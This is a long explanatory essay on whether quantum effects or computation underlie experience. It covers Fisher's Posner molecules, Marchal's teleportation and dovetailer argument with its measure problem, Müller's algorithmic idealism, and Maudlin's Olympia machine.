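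Stapp could ask a broader question, such as whether the oscillation is roughly the right size. The answer might then stay "yes" for some time, but ordinary forces in the brain would determine how long, and asking more often wouldn't extend that time. Repeated measurement therefore can't give attention the control Stapp wants unless the relevant part of the brain is isolated from its surroundings. Georgiev leaves open the possibility that a "decoherence-free subspace", a set of states that the surroundings don't disturb, could provide this isolation, but nobody has identified one that does so in a brain. Bourget thinks the objections from decoherence fail and that Stapp's serious problems are different ones, but the problem of timing remains even if decoherence in general is no obstacle.

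### Why Marchal is unaffected

Marchal's argument doesn't require coherence in the brain, since he derives probabilities from the many computations that could continue a person's present state. Fast decoherence even makes his starting point easier to accept. Tegmark concludes that nothing is fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain as a classical neural network, which is the kind of replacement a computationalist has in mind.

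Decoherence also makes it easier to suppose that a scanner could copy Marchal's traveller. Quantum theory rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's thoughts depended on such a state, the scanner could not produce two exact copies. If they depend only on which neurons are connected and how they fire, this rule doesn't prevent the copying. But Tegmark's calculation can't establish computationalism, because a brain could be classical and still have experiences that no digital copy would share.

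### Spins that last for minutes

Matthew Fisher arrived at his proposal about Posner molecules by looking for something in the brain that decoheres slowly, and he found one candidate, the spins of atomic nuclei. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, notes that these spins interact so weakly with their surroundings that they can stay coherent for five minutes or more. That is about 10¹⁶ times longer than Tegmark's estimate for a single ion.

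Fisher chose phosphorus because its nucleus has spin ½ and so doesn't respond to the changing electric fields around it. Nuclei with larger spins do respond, and they lose coherence faster. Cells constantly break down ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, and this can release pyrophosphate, a pair of linked phosphates. In the review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), Betony Adams and Francesco Petruccione describe how an enzyme then splits the pair in a way that depends on its spins. The two phosphorus nuclei should separate in an entangled state.

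Each phosphate would next join a Posner molecule, a cluster with the formula Ca₉(PO₄)₆. Almost all of the cluster's calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) compares this to a design for a quantum computer that embeds phosphorus in spinless silicon. Fisher supposes that neurons take up these clusters, and that whether two clusters bind depends on their spins. Bound clusters would break up and release calcium, which would make the neuron more likely to release transmitter. Entangled clusters in two neurons could therefore correlate the neurons' firing.

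Tegmark had argued that consciousness couldn't be quantum even if some unknown process in the brain had a long decoherence time, because the process would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. This argument rules out a conscious state that consists of a coherent pattern of firing, but not Fisher's proposal. A quantum computer also loses its coherence when someone reads the result, but only after it has finished computing.

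Calculations since 2015 have been less favourable to Posner molecules. Thomas Player and Peter Hore estimated in 2018 that their entanglement could last at most 37 minutes and would probably end much sooner. In 2023 Shivang Agarwal and colleagues simulated the molecules with a more realistic, irregular shape and found that the entanglement lasted less than a second, though in smaller calcium phosphate clusters it could last hundreds of seconds. Gassab and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet studied the coherence of Posner clusters experimentally. In their own simulation, a central spin was well protected by four surrounding spins, which they took to represent the oxygen atoms in a phosphate. Ordinary oxygen nuclei have no spin, so the result has little bearing on real phosphate.

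Fisher also proposed a test with lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Lithium's two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, are nearly identical chemically. If a lithium ion replaced calcium inside a Posner molecule, its nucleus could disturb the phosphorus spins. Lithium-7 responds about 50 times more strongly to electric fields than lithium-6, so the two isotopes might affect behaviour differently.

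There is some evidence that lithium-6 and lithium-7 affect behaviour differently. In a 1986 study, mother rats given lithium-6 groomed and nursed their pups more than those given lithium-7. In 2020 Aaron Ettenberg, Fisher and colleagues used ketamine to make rats hyperactive, and found that lithium-6 calmed them for longer than lithium-7. Neither experiment measured a phosphorus spin. Lithium-6 is also about 14 per cent lighter than lithium-7, which could change how fast it moves through channels and into cells. A stronger test would be to disrupt the spins without changing the chemistry and see whether the difference disappears.

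Even if Fisher is right about the chemistry, the effect on thought may be small. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that his mechanism might change the rates of reactions in the brain but would hardly amount to quantum computing. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out which operations the spins could perform, but assumes that Fisher's conjectures are correct.

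### What biologists have found in neurons

Quantum effects occur in living cells. The 2026 review *Quantum biology* describes enzymes in which hydrogen tunnels through energy barriers. Replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, slows the enzymes' reactions more than classical theory predicts. Electrons also tunnel in mitochondria, which neurons depend on for energy.

Evidence for longer-lasting coherence has weakened, even in the best-known case, photosynthesis. Experiments in the late 2000s seemed to show that photosynthetic proteins keep electrons in coherent superpositions for hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Researchers later attributed at least part of the signal to molecular vibrations. Birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electron spins in the eye, but nobody has shown that entanglement between the spins helps them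 do it.

The evidence for quantum effects in neural signalling is much weaker. Besides its claim about transmitter release, the review says that ion channels "may exploit tunnelling", and it calls Orch OR "highly debated". Tunnelling is plausible for protons. By the rough estimate used earlier for Beck and Eccles, their quantum motion exceeds their thermal motion over distances up to about 0.25 nanometres. A potassium ion is 39 times as heavy, which reduces the limit to about 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Potassium is therefore much more likely to get through a channel by thermal motion than by tunnelling.

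## How does Marchal derive physics from the claim that minds are computations?

Marchal uses a series of thought experiments to argue that if minds are computations, the laws of physics must follow from facts about computation. His argument needs no quantum effects in the brain. He doesn't try to show that minds are computations, and in *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) accepts that a convinced materialist could take the argument as a reason to reject that hypothesis.

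### Saying yes to the doctor

Marchal calls his hypothesis "comp", short for computationalism, and it combines a claim about minds with one about computers and one about arithmetic.

The claim about minds, called comp, is that there is some level of description at which a correct digital replacement for a person's brain would leave their experience unchanged. Marchal calls this the substitution level. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, describes a series of offers from a doctor to replace a patient's brain with a computer. The doctor might copy only the strengths of the connections between neurons, or simulate the brain's chemistry and electricity as well, or simulate every particle in it. A patient who would accept at least one of these offers accepts comp. Marchal even allows the "brain" to include the whole galaxy, as long as a computer could simulate it.

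An ordinary computer could also replace a quantum brain, because it can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. The rule against copying an unknown quantum state would not prevent copying the patient's state after the replacement, because that state would then be a list of digits.

Marchal thinks nobody can know the substitution level. Asking the patient afterwards doesn't help, because a replacement that behaved like the patient would say all was well in any case. He therefore describes saying yes to the doctor as an "act of faith".

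The claim about computers is Church's thesis, named after the mathematician Alonzo Church. In Marchal's version, all universal computers can compute the same functions of whole numbers. Given enough time and memory, a telephone can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, so it doesn't matter which of them runs a mind.

Comp assumes that the truths of arithmetic don't depend on people or on a physical universe. One plus one makes two, and a given program either stops eventually or doesn't, whether or not anyone runs it. Comp doesn't include the much stronger claim that only numbers exist.

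### Teleportation and delay

In step one, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller at or below the substitution level, destroys the body and sends the data to Helsinki, where another machine builds a new body from local materials. If people can survive getting a digital brain, they can survive this too, because in both cases a correct copy of the relevant information replaces the original.

Marchal uses two diaries to define the first-person and third-person views. The first-person view is what the traveller writes in a diary he carries with him, which the machines destroy and rebuild along with him. The third-person view is what an onlooker writes in the other diary. These definitions let Marchal discuss what a person finds out without first giving a theory of consciousness.

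Step two adds a delay of a year before the machine in Helsinki starts. The onlooker records the delay, but the traveller can't, because they wake up in a room with no window or calendar. The first-person view therefore leaves out a delay of any length.

### Washington and Moscow

In step three, the traveller is scanned and recreated in both Washington and Moscow. Before the scan, he can correctly say that friends will be able to telephone him in both cities. He can't say which city he will record in his diary, because neither copy will write "I am in both". Marchal assigns each city a probability of ½ by symmetry, since swapping the two would make no difference to the traveller.

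Suppose every copy returns to Brussels and goes through the machine again, for ten rounds in all. There are then 1,024 travellers, and each possible sequence of ten cities appears in exactly one diary. Moscow appears four to six times in 672 of the diaries, or about 66 per cent, and all ten times in only one. Most copies would conclude from their diaries that something like a coin toss had chosen the city each time, although the onlooker could have written out all 1,024 diaries in advance. After 100 rounds, Moscow would appear between 40 and 60 times in about 96 per cent of the diaries.

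If a group goes through the machine together, its members wake up in the same city and can settle bets about which city it would be. To them, the result looks like an ordinary random event that everyone can see. Marchal calls this the first-person plural point of view. It could explain why physicists in the same laboratory agree about the result of an experiment.

### Unequal delays, survivors and simulations

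In step four, the traveller is rebuilt in Washington at once and in Moscow a year later. Neither copy can notice the delay, so Marchal concludes that the odds are the same as in step three.

This conclusion needs an assumption that step two doesn't supply. A delay that nobody can detect afterwards might still have affected the odds, just as loading a coin changes its odds even though a coin that has landed heads looks the same either way. Marchal has to assume that the odds depend only on the computations that could continue the traveller's state, and not on when or where those computations take place. This is natural if a mind is a computation, but the patient who said yes to the doctor agreed only to a claim about survival, not one about probability.

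In step five, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without harming them and sends the data to Amsterdam, where a copy is built. Marchal treats this as a duplication to Brussels and Amsterdam with no delay in Brussels, so someone who walks into the scanner has an even chance of walking out in Amsterdam. He admits that this is counterintuitive, because the scan is only a very detailed picture and people don't usually fear pictures of themselves. If the traveller was certain of staying in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam will know that this was a mistake but will never convince the one who stayed.

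The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as whichever later candidate continues them most closely. If closeness includes staying in the same place, the traveller is the person in Brussels, and the one in Amsterdam is somebody new. Marchal says comp excludes this version of Nozick's view. The assumption about odds in step four does exclude it, but the doctor's offer alone doesn't, because the patient's old brain is gone and there is no rival candidate.

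Step six replaces the rebuilt body and the city with simulations. A digital brain can receive its signals from a program as easily as from eyes and ears, so the copy can't tell that it is in a simulation, at least for a time that depends on how detailed the simulation is. Marchal again leaves the odds unchanged, so he gives a simulated Moscow the same odds as the real one.

### A program that runs every program

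Step seven introduces a computer that runs all possible programs. It can't run them one after another, because it would get stuck on the first one that never finishes. It can't skip such programs either, because no general method can identify them all.

Marchal proves this with a short argument. Suppose a programming language could express every computable function that always gives an answer, and no others. List its programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which takes a whole number as input, and define

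g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

This function always gives an answer, so the list must contain a program for it, say Pₖ. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. A universal language must therefore include programs that never finish, and no method can remove exactly those programs, because it would produce the impossible list.

The universal dovetailer avoids getting stuck by switching between programs. It runs one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After 1,000 rounds it has run 1,000 steps of program 1 and one step of program 1,000. It never finishes, but it eventually reaches every step of every program, with every possible input.

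The dovetailer can be a short program. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, makes the related point that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing only ours. Similarly, asking for all the whole numbers takes fewer words than specifying one number with a million random digits.

Marchal supposes that the physical universe is large and durable enough for a dovetailer to run forever. If comp is true, the dovetailer will eventually reach the computational state of a woman who is about to drop a pen. It will reach that state infinitely often, because infinitely many programs agree up to that moment and then differ. By the earlier steps, it doesn't matter how long the dovetailer takes to get there, whether the woman's original body still exists or whether her surroundings are simulated. All these computations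 are possible continuations of her present state, s. Her chance of seeing the pen fall is therefore

P(fall) = W(computations through s in which it falls) / W(all computations through s)

where W is the total weight of a set of computations. On this view, the pen's fall is no longer a consequence of gravity acting on a particular pen. The law of gravity describes what happens in the continuations that carry most of the weight. Marchal calls this a reversal, in which physics becomes a branch of the psychology of machines.

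Two of these computations can be identical down to the substitution level but differ in finer details. Both continue the woman's state, so those details are undetermined until they make a difference to her. Marchal compares this to the many histories of quantum theory, although the seven steps do not imply that the histories interfere.

A defender of ordinary physics can reply that the universe is too small or short-lived to run enough of the dovetailer. Standish notes that this reply would fail in a many-worlds universe, which already contains every possible human experience. In his eighth step, Marchal tries to rule out the reply for any universe by arguing that experience doesn't need a physical computer.

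### The measure problem

The formula for the pen predicts nothing until somebody specifies the weights, which Marchal hasn't done. Finding these weights is called the measure problem.

Simple counting won't work, because there are infinitely many computations in which the pen falls and infinitely many in which it rises. If a list alternates between the two, falls make up half of any long stretch. But the same computations can be listed with two falls for every rise, and then the share is two-thirds. The dovetailer's own order can't settle the share, because it depends on the programming language. Marchal's assumption in step four, which makes every part of the dovetailer's run count, also makes the timing irrelevant.

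Marchal suggests that the weights belong to infinite histories rather than to finite stretches of computation. He adds that assigning them first requires settling when two computations count as the same, which he calls "rather hard to define". For example, if two identical simulations of Moscow run beside one simulation of Washington, the seven steps don't determine whether the chance of finding oneself in Moscow is a half or two-thirds.

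The weights also have to explain why the world has laws. If falling and rising had equal weight every time somebody dropped a pen, ten drops would give 1,024 equally weighted records. Only one would show ten falls, just as only one traveller wakes up in Moscow every time. Most possible records have no pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of ones and zeros of a given length have a description more than ten digits shorter than the sequence. Since people do see pens fall reliably, either the correct weights strongly favour lawful futures or comp is false.

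Standish proposes a weighting that might do this. Each program gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in binary digits, so a program ten digits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. A computation's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that eventually run it. The total for all computations is infinite, but Standish divides the weight of a person's next state by that of the present one, which gives a finite number. Favouring short programs is promising because physical laws are short descriptions of long records.

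These ratios aren't yet probabilities, though, because they can add up to more than 1. The dovetailer is one of the programs in the sum, and it runs both the computation in which the pen falls and the one in which it rises, so its full weight is added to each.

The dovetailer also limits the advantage of lawful computations. If the dovetailer is 1,000 binary digits long, every computation has a weight between 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 1. But the number of possible records doubles with every yes-or-no observation, reaching 2¹⁰¹⁰ after 1,010 observations. Together, the lawless records then outweigh any single lawful computation by a factor of about a thousand. Lawful futures would need to be produced by far more computations, which brings back the problem of how to count them.

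In *My view of Bruno's theory*, a discussion on an internet mailing list, Grayson (2020) complains that the theory "predicts everything, so it predicts nothing". He argues that if all computations occur, every possible value of the gravitational constant occurs in some of them, and we can't work out from arithmetic which value is ours. Marchal replied that physics is a statistic on all the computations relative to a person's state, and that comp determines it completely. This answers the complaint in principle, since a weighting of the computations would make some observations likely and others unlikely. But without the weighting, Marchal can't calculate the constant.

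Marchal also distinguishes laws, which hold for every possible observer, from "geography", such as the existence of the Moon. He could therefore say that the gravitational constant is geography and needs no derivation. But the seven steps don't determine which features of the world are laws, so they don't establish how much physics Marchal has to derive. Marchal himself postpones the numbers and uses the logic of self-reference to find out which statements would have probability 1.

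### Does "where will I be?" have an answer?

The formula for the pen extends the probabilities of step three to all computations, so it works only if those probabilities exist. Standish accepts that the traveller can't predict the city, but he calls the question of what a person will experience next ill-posed, because nothing makes one of the future selves the real one.

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, develop this objection. They imagine that a machine duplicates a woman called Freya while she sleeps. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before the experiment, Freya may want to assign a probability to "the colour I will see", but this phrase doesn't pick out a single colour, because two people will each see one. Classical physics predicts both observations but gives no probability for "hers".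 Any probability from 0 to 1 would be consistent with everything an outsider could measure.

In their version, the machine then erases the copies' memories of the rooms and merges them back into one Freya. She is continuous with both copies, so it is unclear whether "I was in the green room" is true of her.

Marchal answers by asking what the traveller's diary will contain. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because there will be two diaries, and "my diary" is as ambiguous as "I". But if the traveller writes down beforehand that he will see a particular city, one copy will find that he was wrong. Each copy also learns which city he is in by looking out of the window, and the traveller couldn't have told him this. This establishes that the traveller can't predict what he will see, but not that the possible results have probabilities.

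Marchal defends the value of ½ by appealing to symmetry, bets and repeated trials. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in Moscow will break even on average across the two copies. But the average matters only if the traveller cares about both copies equally, as a parent might when dividing money between two children.

The appeal to repeated trials is circular. After ten rounds, 66 per cent of the diaries record between four and six Moscows, but the traveller can infer what to expect from this only if all the diaries have equal weight. If waking up in Moscow had a weight of ¾ in each round and Washington ¼, the diaries would be the same, but the 17 per cent with seven or more Moscows would carry 78 per cent of the weight.

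Jones and Müller trace the equal odds to a principle of indifference proposed by the philosopher Adam Elga, under which people should give the same probability to being any one of several identical copies. They point out that this principle is added to physics rather than derived from it, and that it leads to strange results. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while Freya and her friend Wigner are asleep. If it lands heads, a machine replaces Freya with 99 copies. If it lands tails, nothing happens. Wigner gives tails a probability of ½. On Elga's principle, together with an assumption about when new information is irrelevant, Freya should give it only 1 per cent. She and Wigner can both be reasonable in expecting different things, even though they know the same facts about the coin.

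Marchal says that he uses ½ "just to simplify the presentation" and that the uncertainty might eventually need a measure other than a probability. His later steps require only that some measure exists and that delays and simulations don't change it. He could also reply to the objection that if copying leaves nothing to expect, and a dovetailer is constantly producing continuations of everyone's present state, then nobody has a reason to expect a dropped pen to fall. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must supply a measure, deny that the dovetailer runs or reject comp. The argument gives no reason to prefer any one of these choices.

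### Counting worlds

The same dispute occurs over Everett's many-worlds interpretation. Marchal regards quantum indeterminacy as a special case of the traveller's indeterminacy, because an observer who obeys quantum laws is a kind of machine, and the measurement in effect duplicates it.

Quantum experiments show that counting copies equally can give the wrong probabilities. When a magnetic field has tipped an electron's spin by 60 degrees, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of ¾. The observer still divides into one who sees "up" and one who sees "down", so ten such measurements produce 1,024 records, as the ten rounds of travel do. The table compares weighting these records equally with weighting them by the Born rule.

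| Number of "up" results in ten | Records | Share with equal weights | Share by the Born rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 66% | 22% |
| 7 to 10 | 176 | 17% | 78% |

Physicists observe the frequencies in the last column. If quantum chance is a case of Marchal's indeterminacy, his weights can't come from simply counting the different experiences that follow.

In Everett's theory, the amplitudes in the quantum state could serve as weights, but its defenders have to explain why an observer should use the squares of the amplitudes as probabilities when every result occurs. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to derive this rule from principles of rational choice, but critics dispute whether those principles are justified. Marchal has a harder task, because arithmetic does not already contain amplitudes and he must first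 derive them from it.

### Müller's programme

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, asks a similar question but chooses a weighting at the outset. In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) starts with "What will I see next?" and assumes that this question always has an objective, probabilistic answer. He represents an observer's state as a string of ones and zeros, which contains the observer's memories and present observations, conscious or not. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. He doesn't assume an external world.

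He uses algorithmic probability to calculate the chances. A universal computer is fed random digits, as if from coin tosses, until it has printed the observer's present state. The chance that the next digit it prints will be 1 is then the observer's chance of getting a 1. Short programs are more likely to turn up among random digits, so the rule favours futures that continue a simple pattern. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) gives the chance of a zero after n ones in a row as typically of the order of 1/n. Someone who has seen a thousand pens fall should therefore expect the next one to fall too, whereas equal weights would make the chance one half.

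This rule also avoids the problem with Standish's sum. A program counts only towards the string it prints, so a dovetailer doesn't add weight to everything it runs.

Müller proves that this produces apparent laws of nature. For any set of probabilistic laws that a computer can calculate, there is a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ that the observer's chances will come to match those laws ever more closely, where K is the length in digits of the shortest program that calculates them. This minimum probability is highest for the simplest laws. To such an observer, there will seem to be an external world that started in a simple state and has followed simple laws ever since.

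He also explains how observers can share a world. If a woman sees a friend whose brain contains enough information about their surroundings, the friend's own chances of having particular experiences next will closely match those the woman would calculate from the laws of her world. But the two can differ. Suppose an experimenter puts a giant pink rabbit into a simulated world next to a being called Charlie. This doesn't change Charlie's state, so her own chances stay the same, and she will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen sees the rabbit, but it no longer reliably shows what Charlie experiences. Marchal's theory has a similar result, because it also treats any one simulation as only one of the computations that continue a person's state.

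Müller's programme differs from Marchal's in that the number of copies makes no difference to the odds. If the machines built one traveller in Washington and a thousand in Moscow, the traveller's chances would depend only on how easily a computer could produce each experience from his present state. Müller answers a question that Marchal leaves open, but he does so by postulate. Someone could accept that minds are computations and still reject algorithmic probability as the measure of what they will experience. Müller's results therefore show that a suitable weighting can make lawful experience likely, but not that comp requires this weighting.

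Müller also expects to recover less of physics than Marchal does. His theory predicts that the laws of physics will be simple and probabilistic, but it doesn't predict the specific laws, and he says it won't help with particle physics or quantum gravity. In the version he has proofs for, an observer's state can only grow, so observers never forget anything. He is trying to remove this restriction without losing the theorems.

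Marchal hasn't derived quantum theory either. He has a preliminary theorem that observers could find correlations that break Bell's limits without being able to use them to send signals, but he thinks the theorem still rests on too many assumptions. He deliberately left quantum theory out of his postulates, so that if they turn out to predict only classical behaviour, that will count as evidence against them.

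## Can experience depend on computation without physical activity?

The first seven steps of Marchal's argument leave ordinary physics intact if the universe is too small to run the dovetailer. Marchal calls this escape ad hoc but admits that it is logically possible. In his eighth step, he tries to rule it out by arguing that experience doesn't depend on the physical activity of a brain or computer.

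Marchal attacks physical supervenience, the claim that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during that period. Brain researchers rely on something like this claim when they match a person's brain activity with what the person feels at the same moment.

### A dream on film

Marchal first presented his filmed-graph argument in French in 1988. In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) retells it with a character called Alice, who has a digital brain. The brain consists of NOR gates, simple switches that output 1 only if all their inputs are 0. Engineers can build any digital circuit from them. Alice is dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. A dreamer takes in almost nothing from outside and hardly moves, so Marchal can leave her surroundings out of the story.

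He then rebuilds the brain without changing the computation. He spreads the circuit out flat between two sheets of glass and uses beams of light instead of wires. A special liquid crystal fills the space between the sheets. Whenever light falls on the line between two gates, the crystal fires a laser beam along that line to the next gate. The argument then has four stages:

1. An engineer saves the state of the circuit at the start of the dream, lets the dream run and films the circuit. If computationalism is true, Alice has the dream.
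2. The engineer restores the starting state and runs the circuit again, but some gates fail. A projector throws the film onto the glass, exactly aligned and in time, so that light falls wherever a broken gate should have sent a signal. The working gates receive the same signals as before.
3. More gates fail, until none works. The film now causes every flash, and no gate computes anything.
4. The same lines have lit up in the same order each time. If the same physical activity always produces the same experience, Alice has had the same dream each time, the last time because of a film.

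In *MGA 3*, Marchal (2008) argues that this is absurd. He assumes that removing a part changes nothing if the part makes no difference to what the system is actually doing. For example, someone who uses only 990 of a computer's 1,000 processors can throw the other ten away. A hole in a cinema screen or in the film doesn't affect the rest of the picture, so Marchal removes the screen and then the film, which would leave Alice dreaming because of an empty projector.

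Removing the film differs from removing the spare processors, though. The processors were doing nothing, whereas a hole in the film removes some of the light, which is the activity the dream is supposed to depend on.

Marchal also imagines the frames of the film standing beside a railway line, each with a lamp behind it, so that passengers on a passing train see a moving picture. Since the film doesn't need an audience, he then removes the train, leaving only a row of still pictures. A defender of physical supervenience can reject this replacement too, because the row of pictures doesn't change from moment to moment as the light on Alice's glass did.

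A more natural point to object is when the film takes over from the gates. Each flash in the first run caused later flashes, but the projector causes all the flashes in the replay. Similarly, two actors reciting a recorded conversation say the same words as the original speakers but aren't answering each other. If physical activity includes what causes what, the replay isn't the same activity as the first run.

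Kory Heath raised a difficulty for this objection in a reply to Marchal on the mailing list where *MGA 2* appeared. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Suppose a huge grid contains conscious creatures, and a programmer stores each successive state of the grid. Heath doubted that experience could come from copying the stored states back into the grid one after another, which is like flipping through a picture book. But the programmer could also compute half the cells and copy the other half. Anyone who thinks that computed creatures have experiences and copied ones don't has to explain what, if anything, a creature experiences when half its brain is copied.

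Another objection is that a computation includes what the machine would have done in other circumstances. If one gate had started in another state, the working circuit would have behaved differently, but the film would have shown the same pictures. A computationalist can therefore say that the film computes nothing and that Alice stopped dreaming as her gates failed. Marchal thinks a machine designed by the philosopher Tim Maudlin answers this objection. Marchal also says he is no longer satisfied with his own presentation of the film argument, and that Maudlin's is better in some respects.

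### Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asks how little a machine could do while still running a program. He uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. What it does next depends on the symbol and its internal state. He supposes that a certain program produces a toothache when run on a certain tape, and imagines a clockwork machine called Klara running it. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

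Maudlin then designs another machine, Olympia, for this one run. He puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe so their contents always match. Klara's work on the tape is now a single pass from left to right.

A simple arm can make that pass instead. Its hose fills the troughs Klara would have filled, and it strikes rods to drain the ones Klara would have emptied. The tape goes through the same changes. But the arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so, like Alice's film, it isn't processing information.

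Maudlin restores the missing responses with idle machinery. At each trough he fixes a float at the level the water should have when the arm arrives, and adds a latch that releases the float as the arm passes. A chain connects the float to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds frozen in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If the trough's contents are as expected, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls out the block, which starts the copy running, and another chain stops the arm. Everything has gone as expected up to that point, so the copy starts in the right state and carries on as Klara would have. A run of 1,000 troughs needs 1,001 copies, because an extra one has to take over when the arm reaches the end.

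Olympia now does what Klara would do, whatever the tape contains. A Turing machine's program is only a table of what the machine would do in each state with each symbol, so Olympia runs the same program as Klara. But on the toothache tape, none of the copies move, the chains stay slack, and the copies' gears don't even need to touch.

| Machine | Activity on the toothache tape | Responds correctly to other tapes? | Toothache, if running the program decides |
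|---|---|---|---|
| Klara | Clockwork and water | Yes | Yes |
| Arm alone | Arm and water | No | No |
| Olympia | Arm, water and latches | Yes | Yes |
| Olympia with the copies jammed | Arm, water and latches | No | No |

The last two rows show the problem. To jam a copy, somebody only has to hang a thin piece of metal between its gears, where it touches nothing unless the copy starts. Three claims then conflict:

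- Experience depends on computation, so a machine that runs the right program has the toothache and one that performs only a trivial computation doesn't.
- Experience depends on the physical activity taking place at the time.
- Idle parts that affect nothing make no difference to that activity.

The pieces of metal stop the toothache if experience depends on computation, but they can't stop it if experience depends on present activity and the idle parts don't affect that activity.

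Maudlin defends the claim about idle parts with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes pins that the ball never goes near, the ball still takes the same path for the same reasons, although removing them might have changed its path from another starting point. He also imagines Olympia's chains slowly rusting. The toothache would have to stop as soon as the chains became too weak to pull out the blocks, even though they never actually pull them.

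The same problem arises for a brain. Suppose the same neurons fire in exactly the same pattern on two occasions, but in between a surgeon cuts a connection that played no part in the firing either time. A computationalist who counts every response the brain could have given as part of its computation has to allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second.

Maudlin therefore gives up the idea that running the right program is enough for experience, though he thinks it may still be necessary. Marchal keeps computationalism and denies that experience depends on present physical activity. Neither relies on the claim that a mind can't be made of clockwork or water, and Maudlin says that, for all he knows, a suitable arrangement of troughs and hoses could have a toothache.

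### Does Olympia really compute?

The philosopher Eric Barnes replied in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water level in a trough helps to cause Klara's next move when she reads it, but it has no effect on Olympia's arm as the arm passes. The water may be holding up a float, but a still float doesn't drive anything. On this view, Olympia isn't computing on the toothache tape, whether or not the copies are jammed. There is no toothache in either case, and the three claims no longer conflict.

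Maudlin largely agrees with Barnes about Olympia, because he concludes that the physical activity in a system must directly support the responses that make up its program. They disagree about whether a theory with this extra condition is still computational. Maudlin could object that Barnes has changed the definition of computation, because the table for a Turing machine does not specify active causes.

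The condition makes more difference to Marchal. A doctor could still give Alice a working digital brain, since its inputs would cause its activity. But her experience would then depend on physical causes, and neither the film nor Olympia would give any reason to think it could occur without them. Marchal could ask how much of the activity the input has to cause, as Heath did about the half-copied creature. Ordinary computers often store a result and look it up later instead of recomputing it. Barnes's condition doesn't by itself determine how much of a brain could work this way before its experience changed.

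In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. A computationalist could use this distinction to say that a toothache depends only on the steps a machine takes, not on the parts of the algorithm it never reaches. But Olympia's arm also goes through a sequence of distinct states and makes all the right changes to the tape. The computationalist therefore needs a further condition, such as Barnes's, to explain why these don't count as the same steps.

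In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) says that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, meaning the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. For example, a glass in a padded box is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if somebody dropped the box. Similarly, a piece of metal beside a gear might prevent the gear from turning without changing what the gear is disposed to do. Klein concludes that computation doesn't require extra structure, so idle machinery can't affect whether it occurs.

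This deals well with the pieces of metal, but the arm has no disposition of its own to respond to the water. If the copies don't count as part of the computation, Klein has to accept that Olympia isn't running Klara's program on the toothache tape. He also needs to say which properties are intrinsic to a computer, since a program depends on both what each part can do and how the parts are connected.

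According to Standish, Klein has also argued that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, a Turing machine with an extra device that supplies answers without computing them. Olympia's arm already contains the results of Klara's run, as Alice's film contains the results of her dream. Klein concludes that experience shouldn't be expected to depend on this sort of computation. But Olympia produces no answer that Klara couldn't have computed, so the difference between them is again how the activity comes about.

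A computationalist could instead accept that idle parts matter to experience. This is reasonable for intelligence, which consists partly in what someone would do in other situations. It is harder to accept for a toothache, which seems to consist only in what is happening at the time. Maudlin adds that computationalists often defend their view by imagining a surgeon who replaces neurons with silicon chips one at a time. People expect the patient's experience to survive because the pattern of activity stays the same. A computationalist who thinks that an untouched piece of metal could end a toothache can't rely on that expectation. The position is strange but not contradictory, and it doesn't require giving up the physical world, because idle parts are still physical.

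Standish points out that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, then in some other branch of reality the tape is different and one of Olympia's idle copies runs. This avoids the conflict only if a toothache in one branch can depend on gears turning in another, which is at least as strange as its depending on idle gears in its own branch.

### From computation to arithmetic

Even if experience doesn't depend on present physical activity, it could depend on other physical facts. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends on who printed it, not on what is happening to it now. Standish notes that Alice's film exists only because her brain once computed the dream, and that it would have been different if the dream had been different. He says Marchal avoids this problem by asking whether the replay produces an experience at the time and place of the replay. If it doesn't, the dream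 belongs to the original computation, which was a physical event.

Marchal links a pain to a class of computations that exist timelessly in arithmetic, rather than to a machine's state at a particular time and place. He argues that only the class covers everything the machine would have done with other inputs. But the class might still need a physical instance to produce experience, just as a melody that isn't tied to any one performance must still be performed to be heard.

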